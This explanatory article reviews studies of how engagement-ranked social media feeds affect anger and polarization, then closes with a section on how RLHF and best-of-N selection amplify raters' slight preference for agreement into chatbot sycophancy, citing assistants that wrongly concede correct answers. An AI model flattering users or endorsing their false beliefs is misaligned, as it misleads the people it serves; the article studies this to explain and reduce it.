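A reply now has ten times the weight of a like, as in the example above. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. Some users were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are rare, so they need a large negative weight to matter. A 0.1% chance that a user will report a post takes 0.234 off its score for that user, slightly more than the 0.2 that a 40% chance of a like adds.

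The formula also gives 0.004 points for each second that X expects a user to spend on a post, so 125 expected seconds add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. Narayanan had been pleased that the 2023 formula apparently ignored pauses while scrolling, because people often stare at things they would never choose to share. This small weight may have little effect, but X predicts viewing time for every post, while most users don't reply to most posts they see.

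What ends up in a feed depends on both the weights and the model's predictions of which posts people will like, reply to or report. In 2023 Twitter withheld the trained models and the data behind them to protect users' privacy, so researchers had to compare the feeds that real users received.

### Angrier tweets, and political tweets that users did not want

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected data to compare Twitter's ranked feed with two alternatives. Their 806 participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said which ones they wanted more of. They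 also judged each author's emotions and their own.

The table shows how far the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones. The units are standard deviations of the answers about chronological tweets.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants more tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

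If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. For political tweets, the figure would be about 77%.

Ranking also raised partisanship and hostility towards the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24. After reading the ranked tweets, people felt worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). These were reactions to single tweets, so they don't show whether the feelings last.

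One of the predictions Milli and colleagues preregistered was that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. But participants wanted its political tweets less than those in a purely chronological feed. Its tweets were also angrier, more partisan and more hostile than those in the timeline based on what participants said they wanted.

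The preference result is smaller and less secure than the anger result. People may overstate in surveys how much they want calmer politics, and economists often trust behaviour over survey answers for this reason. The finding that ranking raised anger has support beyond participants' impressions, since the language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets and gave broadly similar results.

The audit also covered only one short period, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The algorithm influenced the chronological tweets too, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it rewards. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the measured differences would be too small.

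*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed this gap on feeds that put engagement ahead of quality. Everyone interviewed had this gap, so the study helps explain how users experience it but doesn't show how common it is.

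### Replies to posts that clash with a user's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for an action that might cause the mismatch. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and asked them how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and the protection of nature. The researchers used a language model trained on human judgments to identify the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed, then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

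The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with how often those values appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and with how much X's algorithm amplified them. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. On average, the correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts and −0.15 for the algorithm's amplification. So people had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but X's algorithm favoured the posts from those accounts that matched their values less.

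The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second study, Democrats again had a mismatch (−0.20), while Republicans had a slight match (0.04). The evidence that X's ranking worked against users' values is therefore robust for Democrats but weak for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect replies. They recorded what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected and compared the values in those posts with the person's own:

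| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies showed almost no such pattern. Only 6.8% of the recorded actions were replies, yet under the revised 2023 weights each predicted reply counted as much as 27 likes. If a Democrat argues with a post about strict obedience to rules, the model may predict more replies to such posts and show the user more of them. The user may then argue with those too, reinforcing the pattern.

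Stanford's own summary, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, goes further and states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. But likes and reposts, which were far more common than replies, correlated with agreement.

The evidence for the loop is thin. The researchers could analyse 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions (6.8%) were replies. The study was also observational, and the researchers call for experiments to test the cause. Another explanation is possible because X's ranking demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability. This would lower the correlation for anyone who rates those values highly, even someone who never replies.

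Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has supported the reply explanation. He responded to the study by writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said X had since given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. That reduction is Bier's own estimate, and the boost in the published code is smaller than 15x. As JOPR reads the code, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large.

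Even so, a change of this size can reverse the ranking of two posts. If a friend wrote post A and a stranger wrote post B, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10 with X's usual weights. B's score falls from 0.265 to about 0.20 because X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, but B still ranks first. With the higher reply weight for friends, A scores 0.25 and overtakes B, whose score stays the same. The higher weight would also raise the score of an argumentative post from a friend more than that of a pleasant one that nobody answers.

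### Does engagement ranking favour the political right?

In 2021, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues used Twitter's long-running experiment with chronological feeds to measure how ranking affected political content. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking increased the reach of mainstream-right politicians more than that of mainstream-left politicians. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. They had data on nearly two million users and a randomly chosen control group, so there is little doubt that the difference existed, but they did not establish what caused it.

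Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) argue in *Auditing the audits* that averaging over all users hides how the ranking works. They simulated Twitter using 6,363 real French accounts that had taken part in political discussion. They trained models to predict each account's likes and retweets, using volunteers' records of tweets seen, liked and retweeted. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days in March 2023 and saw tweets from followed accounts, either newest first or ranked by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet.

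Across all users, the result resembled the earlier one. The right gained more than the left, and tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6% more often in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. But when Bouchaud and Ramaciotti divided users by their politics, each group mostly saw more of its own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2% more tweets from Communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party.

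A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose 60 users lean right and 40 lean left, and each would see ten tweets from each side in a chronological feed. Ranking shows everyone 15 tweets from their own side and eight from the other. Total views of right-wing tweets rise from 1,000 to 1,220, or 22%, while views of left-wing tweets rise from 1,000 to 1,080, or 8%. The formula is the same for both sides, and the right gains more only because it has more users. Differences in how readily each side likes and retweets its own politicians could have the same effect.

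Whether ranking appears to amplify a group also depends on the measure. Huszár and colleagues counted how many people saw at least one tweet from a group, whereas Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also counted how often the tweets appeared. Ranking showed far-left users more tweets from members of the far-left party La France insoumise but concentrated them on fewer people: 9.7% fewer far-left users saw any of these tweets, yet the tweets appeared 34.4% more often in far-left users' feeds.

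Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that engagement ranking showed far-left users more tweets from far-right politicians, about twice as many from those at 9 on a left–right scale from 0 to 10. This does not fit their conclusion that the ranking "merely" favours content that matches users' politics. Both groups are strongly hostile to elites, which could explain why the model predicted that far-left users would respond to these tweets. If so, the model was matching people on an attitude that a left–right scale does not capture.

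The simulation cannot show why the right benefited on the real Twitter. It covered one country, left out posts from accounts users did not follow, and did not let the system learn from users' responses. Answering the question would require the original experiment's data, broken down by users' politics.

The simulation also left out replies, which may explain why its results differ from those of Epstein and colleagues. In their data, likes and reposts mostly went to posts that fitted a user's values, so a formula based only on those two actions should favour such posts, as the simulated one did. X's formula also gave a large weight to replies, which often went to posts that did not fit. The two studies differ in country, year and what they measured, so this is only a plausible explanation. Adding predicted replies to the simulation and gradually raising their weight would test it directly.

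## Does changing what a feed optimises change its users?

Audits of Twitter found that engagement ranking made feeds angrier and more partisan, but reading those feeds may not change people's opinions. To find out whether it does, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and survey them days or months later. Most of these surveys measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Participants rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), so someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 25 has a gap of 50 points.

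### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments during the 2020 US presidential election. In one of them, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept the usual ranked one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

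People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their affective polarization, views on political issues and political knowledge did not change significantly. Some of the changes may have offset each other, since seeing fewer uncivil posts could make people less hostile while seeing more political posts could make them more hostile.

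Two other experiments changed only part of the Facebook feed. One removed reshared posts, which greatly reduced the political news people saw. Polarization again stayed the same, but participants knew less about current events, because more of the reshared material came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

The other tested the popular idea that "echo chambers" polarize people. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, studied 23,377 users. For about half of them, the feed demoted everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. On a typical day, 92 of the 255 posts this group saw came from like-minded sources, compared with 143 of 267 for the control group. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12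 standard deviations or more on all eight, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

Interference by Meta probably doesn't explain these results, because the company could not block publication and the academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text. A better objection is that the participants had already used the ranked feed before the experiments began. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the effects of that earlier use. They add that polarization might rise more when people see more like-minded content than it falls when they see less. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction.

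### Turning X's ranking on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so outside researchers could test a switch in either direction without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the default ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

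The table compares people who changed feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Turned ranking on | Turned ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
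| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right when people turned ranking on, and hardly moved (0.02) when they turned it off. Three times as many people started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so the experiment would very probably have detected a leftward shift of 0.12 if turning ranking off had caused one. Affective polarization and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

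A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in both feeds for some participants. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Some users then follow these accounts, which adds their posts to the chronological feed too. People who turned ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists, but not liberal ones. The researchers also collected these people's chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never turned ranking on. People who turned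 ranking off kept following the accounts they already followed.

If the same thing happened on Facebook, the people Guess and colleagues moved to a chronological feed still saw posts from many accounts that the ranked feed had led them to follow. Their unchanged opinions would then be weak evidence about how the ranking had affected them in earlier years.

This account is plausible, but it explains less of the Meta results than it may seem to. Affective polarization was one of the main outcomes in the Meta experiments, and on X it did not change even when people turned ranking on. The account also doesn't fit the echo-chamber experiment, in which the feed demoted posts from friends and pages that users already followed. Continuing to follow them could not have kept exposure at its old level.

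Facebook is also much less political than X. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw in Nyhan and colleagues' Facebook data, compared with about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X. Facebook's ranking may therefore have had less political content to reorder.

The evidence from X has gaps too. No participant turned ranking on for seven weeks and then off again, which would have directly tested whether the new opinions last. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from those who had kept the default. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they cannot rule out personality differences, such as a stronger wish for control.

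The shift to the right seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. Yet ranking raised the conservative share of political posts less in their feeds (from 52.4% to 54.2%) than in Democrats' feeds (from 5.4% to 9.3%). A feed's influence therefore probably depends on how receptive its readers are as well as on how much it shows them.

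### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed only one kind of content. They had a language model check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four, and such posts made up about 10.6% of participants' feeds.

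In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed the ten-day experiment. A browser extension left their feeds unchanged for three days, then changed some of them for a week. For half of one group of 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For half of a separate group of 529, it inserted hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which increased the number they saw by 23%.

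People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. In answers given inside the feed, anger and sadness also fell by about four to five points out of 100 among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by a similar amount among those who saw more, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions. Most participants (74.2%) said the extension hadn't affected their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

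The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect only one day after the experiment, and only among people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

Adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding divisive content to a feed has a larger effect than removing it. But the two treatments were not exact opposites, because the extension demoted hostile posts of every kind and inserted only posts that agreed with the reader's politics.

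Likes, reposts and time on X did not change significantly in either group. A platform that demoted such posts might therefore lose little engagement, though an experiment of this size could have missed a small loss that would matter to a company.

### Letting users choose the goal

Demoting hostile posts requires someone to decide which political attitudes a feed should disfavour. A platform could avoid that choice by ranking posts by what each user says they want. Milli and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They scored about twenty tweets per person, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then built a timeline from the ten highest-scoring tweets.

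This timeline was less partisan than Twitter's engagement-ranked feed mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It had less hostility towards the reader's own party and about as much towards the opposing one, so it was more pleasant partly because it showed people less disagreement. Tweets in the two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about the two parties.

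Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and Milli and colleagues broke these ties at random. When they instead favoured the tied tweets without hostility towards the reader's political opponents, the timeline had much less of that hostility and did not contain more like-minded content than the other feeds. This fix never overrides a preference that the user has stated. However, the pool of tweets was very small, and Twitter had picked about half of it for engagement. A platform that searched all its posts might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome.

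People rarely rate posts, so a platform could instead ask them about their general values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let users of X set how much their feed should amplify or dampen each of 19 basic values, such as caring. Epstein and colleagues used the same 19 values. A language model labels the values each post expresses, and the software combines those labels with the user's settings to score the post.

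The new order was almost unrelated to the original. Across 188 feeds, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.06, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A post that ranked above another in X's feed had only a 53% chance of ranking above it in the new one.

In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell which of two unlabelled feeds followed their chosen values and which was X's own. They found this harder when they had adjusted several values at once. The experiments did not test whether the new feeds changed participants' opinions or feelings. Since users often chose values they already held, such a feed could show them more people who think as they do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also discuss the risk that a platform or government could use the same method to impose values on people.

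### Posts that both sides approve of

Bridging-based ranking deals with the like-minded problem by favouring posts that appeal to groups who usually disagree. X uses it to decide which Community Notes (short corrections written by users) to show under a post. Meta has used it as a signal for ranking comments.

One version rates a post by its *lower* score from the two sides:

bridging score = min(score from Democrats, score from Republicans)

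Suppose Democrats would rate post A 5 out of 5 and Republicans would rate it 1, while both would rate post B 3. Both posts average 3, but the bridging score is the lower of the two ratings, so A scores 1, B scores 3, and B ranks higher. A high rating from one side can't make up for a low rating from the other. This rule also demotes true and important posts that only one side wants to read.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this rule and four other rankings. They chose three of the five through a competition among researchers and picked the other two themselves. A browser extension altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American users from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The final sample was 9,386 people, including a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

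| Ranking | What it did | Change in polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
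| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones predicted to interest both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied political leanings | −0.044 |

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Each ranking was estimated to reduce polarization, but the experiment was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another.

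Diverse Approval, which used the formula above, is the most literal test of bridging, and it had no clear effect. The reason may be how the team built it more than the idea itself. The team lacked real approval data from both parties for most posts, so it used a language model to estimate how much an average Democrat and an average Republican would value each one. It did not systematically check these estimates against people's judgments.

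The rankings only slightly changed how much time people spent on the platforms. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Together these changes come to about 15 fewer seconds a day. The increase on X is evidence that a feed can depart from engagement ranking without reducing use. However, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, describes the difference between X and the other two platforms as unexplained.

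Users reported slightly worse experiences. Their scores fell by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen harmful content. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this, with falls of 0.068 and 0.064. News can be depressing, and the inserted posts may have displaced ones from accounts that users cared about. The version that demoted insults and outrage reduced polarization about as much as Add News without a significant fall in reported experience, so it looks like the best of the five for a platform to try first.

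### How much does a small effect matter?

An effect of 0.027 standard deviations is tiny for any one person. If polarization follows a bell curve, a random participant with an altered feed would be less polarized than a random member of the control group 50.8% of the time, compared with 50% if the new rankings had no effect.

Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-point result with a national trend. The thermometer gap in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so 1.5 points equals about two and a half years of growth, or about 6% of the 24-point total. The comparison gives a sense of scale but doesn't show that feeds caused the growth.

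The result could also be a false positive. Stray and colleagues had ten main outcomes, and the effect on polarization passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the rankings did nothing, at least one of ten independent tests would still pass that threshold 40% of the time. But all five rankings changed polarization in the same direction, which suggests a real effect. Piccardi and colleagues also reduced hostility to the other party by changing the content of feeds, though the two experiments aren't quite comparable because Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings about the opposing party, not the gap between feelings about the two parties.

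Low statistical power probably doesn't explain why Nyhan and colleagues found no effect, because their experiment could have detected a change in affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations. A more likely reason is that they changed whose posts people saw, and friends who share a user's politics may post mostly about other things. The later experiments instead selected posts by their content.

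Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, and give three reasons:

- **Phones.** The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones.
- **Other users.** Less polarized people share less polarizing material, so a change in one person's feed could improve their friends' feeds too.
- **Creators.** Politicians, journalists and influencers might write differently if divisive posts no longer reached as many people.

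The first reason is the easiest to quantify. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop. If they all did exactly 30%, and the effect grew in proportion to the share of use with an altered feed, re-ranking everything would narrow the gap by 5 points instead of 1.5. Many participants presumably used desktops more, so 5 points is an upper limit when adjusting for this reason alone.

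The other two reasons are more speculative, because an experiment that changes the feeds of scattered individuals cannot measure how their friends or favourite writers would respond. Creators might also learn which phrases the software classifies as compassionate without becoming any less divisive. Users can adapt too. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded posts, people became more likely to react to the ones that remained, and an engagement-based system could respond to those reactions by showing more like-minded posts.

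Many people also dropped out of the experiment. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and only 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But those who remained may be unusually tolerant of an altered feed, and a platform would have to serve the others too.

Even a larger change in feelings might not change behaviour. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who saw more of it. General trust in other people rose slightly. A review cited by Stray and colleagues found that brief interventions, such as a conversation or a quiz, narrow the thermometer gap by an average of 5.4 points. There are serious doubts about how long such effects last. The main advantage of a ranking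 change is that a platform can keep it running. The six-month experiment suggests that the effect lasts beyond the first few weeks, when the change is still new, but nobody has measured it over years.

Members of the team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky, a social network that lets users choose among feeds made by others. The software would bring such rankings to phones and to groups of friends, but people who pick a bridging feed probably differ from people who don't. To measure effects on friends and creators, a platform would have to randomly assign whole communities to different rankings and compare people's posts as well as their survey answers.

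## How do raters' slight preferences become strong habits in a chatbot?

A chatbot trained with RLHF learns from which of two answers people choose. Even if raters only slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the finished chatbot may agree with users nearly every time. Whether this happens depends on how the reward model converts choices into scores and on how strongly training then favours high scores.

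### From choices to scores

Some companies ask raters how strongly they prefer one answer to the other, on a scale of five or eight points, but often reduce the rating to a win or loss before training, according to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The winning answer only has to be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

The reward model has to turn these wins and losses into a score for each answer. It usually does so with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and links the chance that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ to the difference between their rewards:

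P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>)

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Conversely, if raters choose one answer 55% of the time, the formula gives it a lead of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20 points. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) traces this approach, in which developers fit a reward and then optimise it, to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues.

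### From scores to habits

In the next stage, the language model writes answers and training raises their average reward. A reward model is only a proxy for good answers, so developers also limit how far the chatbot can move from the base model. The objective is

average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure Steck used to compare a list of films with a user's history. β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training favours high rewards more strongly.

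In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), β is instead the strength of the penalty, so their β of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10 here.

This objective has an exact solution:

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to"; the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

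Suppose a user's question contains an error, 40% of the base model's answers agree with it, and each agreeing answer scores one point higher than each correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e<sup>β</sup>, where β is how strongly training favors higher-scoring answers. At β = 1, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.81, so 64% of answers agree. At β = 3, 93% agree. Training can also make a rare fault common. If only 2% of the base model's answers agree, the share rises to 5% at β = 1 and 29% at β = 3.

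A one-point lead is large, because it means raters choose agreement 73% of the time. A slight preference needs more pressure to have the same effect. If raters choose the agreeing answer over a correction in a share w of comparisons, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (w/(1 − w))<sup>β</sup>. The table shows the effect when w is 55% and the base model agrees half the time.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers that agree |
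|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

At β = 1, this chatbot reproduces its raters' preference exactly. Any higher value amplifies that preference, and as β grows, the chatbot's behavior approaches that of the classifier that always picks the most probable label.

### When agreement rises and when it falls

These examples assume that agreement alone determines the reward. Real answers also differ in clarity, length and tone, and Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens in general. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

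change = Cov(A, e<sup>βr</sup>) / Z

Z is the average of e<sup>βr</sup> over the base model's answers, and the covariance is taken over the same answers. If agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e<sup>βr</sup> than corrections do, the covariance is positive and training increases sycophancy. Training reduces sycophancy if the covariance is negative.

An equivalent formula is easier to interpret. If p is the share of base answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e<sup>βr</sup> among agreeing answers and corrections, then

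change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees with the user half the time and zero when it always or never agrees. Training therefore has little sycophancy to amplify in a base model that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes.

When the pressure is low, only the average rewards matter:

change ≈ β × p(1 − p) × Δ

Δ is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. With p = 40%, Δ = 1 and β = 0.1, agreement rises by about 2.4 percentage points.

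At high pressure, the average reward can be misleading because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few best answers. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1 point, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually well written, earn 3. Corrections then average only 0.3 points, so the mean reward favours agreement. Starting from 40%, agreement rises to 45% at β = 0.5, but falls to 38% at β = 1 and to under 2% at β = 3 as the well-written corrections receive more of the weight. Agreement can also increase despite a lower average reward if a few flattering answers score far above everything else.

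A developer can also apply optimisation pressure without any further training, by drawing N answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this best-of-N method, Shapira and colleagues show that

change = N × Cov(A, U<sup>N−1</sup>)

U is an answer's rank, measured as the share of base answers that score no higher. Since only the order of the scores counts, even a tiny gap can have a large effect if it is consistent. If every agreeing answer scores 0.01 points above every correction, the highest-scoring answer agrees whenever at least one of the N answers does. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, where p is the share of base answers that agree. Four draws therefore raise agreement from 40% to 87%, and 32 draws raise it from 2% to 48%. In practice the scores of the two kinds of answer overlap, so the effect is smaller.

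### From raters' bias to the reward gap

Optimisation needs a reward gap to work on, and Shapira and colleagues trace that gap to the raters. They consider every pairing of an agreeing answer y₁ with a correction y₀ and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

B = average of ln [P(y₁ preferred) / P(y₀ preferred)]

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, B equals the mean reward gap Δ. A steady 55% preference for agreement then makes both equal to 0.20.

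B can be negative even when raters choose agreement more often than correction, because log-odds give heavy weight to lopsided results. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so obviously bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of these comparisons, but B is −0.09, so the average reward is higher for correction.

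Real raters may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, they may prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which no set of scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap is still positive if B is greater than ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often raters prefer agreement, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is one percentage point, the threshold is 0.11, so a 55% preference for agreement still guarantees a positive gap. If the average error is two points, the threshold is 0.22, and a 55% preference no longer guarantees one.

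Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect the second cause is strongest when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, as happens when a company rewards a chatbot for its own users' approval. Lambert lists the same arrangement as an open question in data collection. Separate raters could judge the answers instead, but this is impractical for long conversations, which have to continue in real time from the chosen answer. Neither work compares the two arrangements experimentally.

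### What raters and reward models prefer

The best-known evidence that raters favour agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), written by a team mostly at Anthropic. The paper begins by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all sycophantic. For instance, when a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

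"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model used these labels to predict which answer raters preferred and was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

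This slight preference, six points above 50%, is enough to produce a strong habit. In the simplified example with an even split, a 56% preference for agreement would produce 92% agreement at β = 10.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts stating 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed each misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers used another reward model to help pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates. Crowd workers also became less reliable at choosing the explained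 correction as the misconceptions got harder, even though they were not the users who held them. Using raters other than the user would therefore not remove the bias completely.

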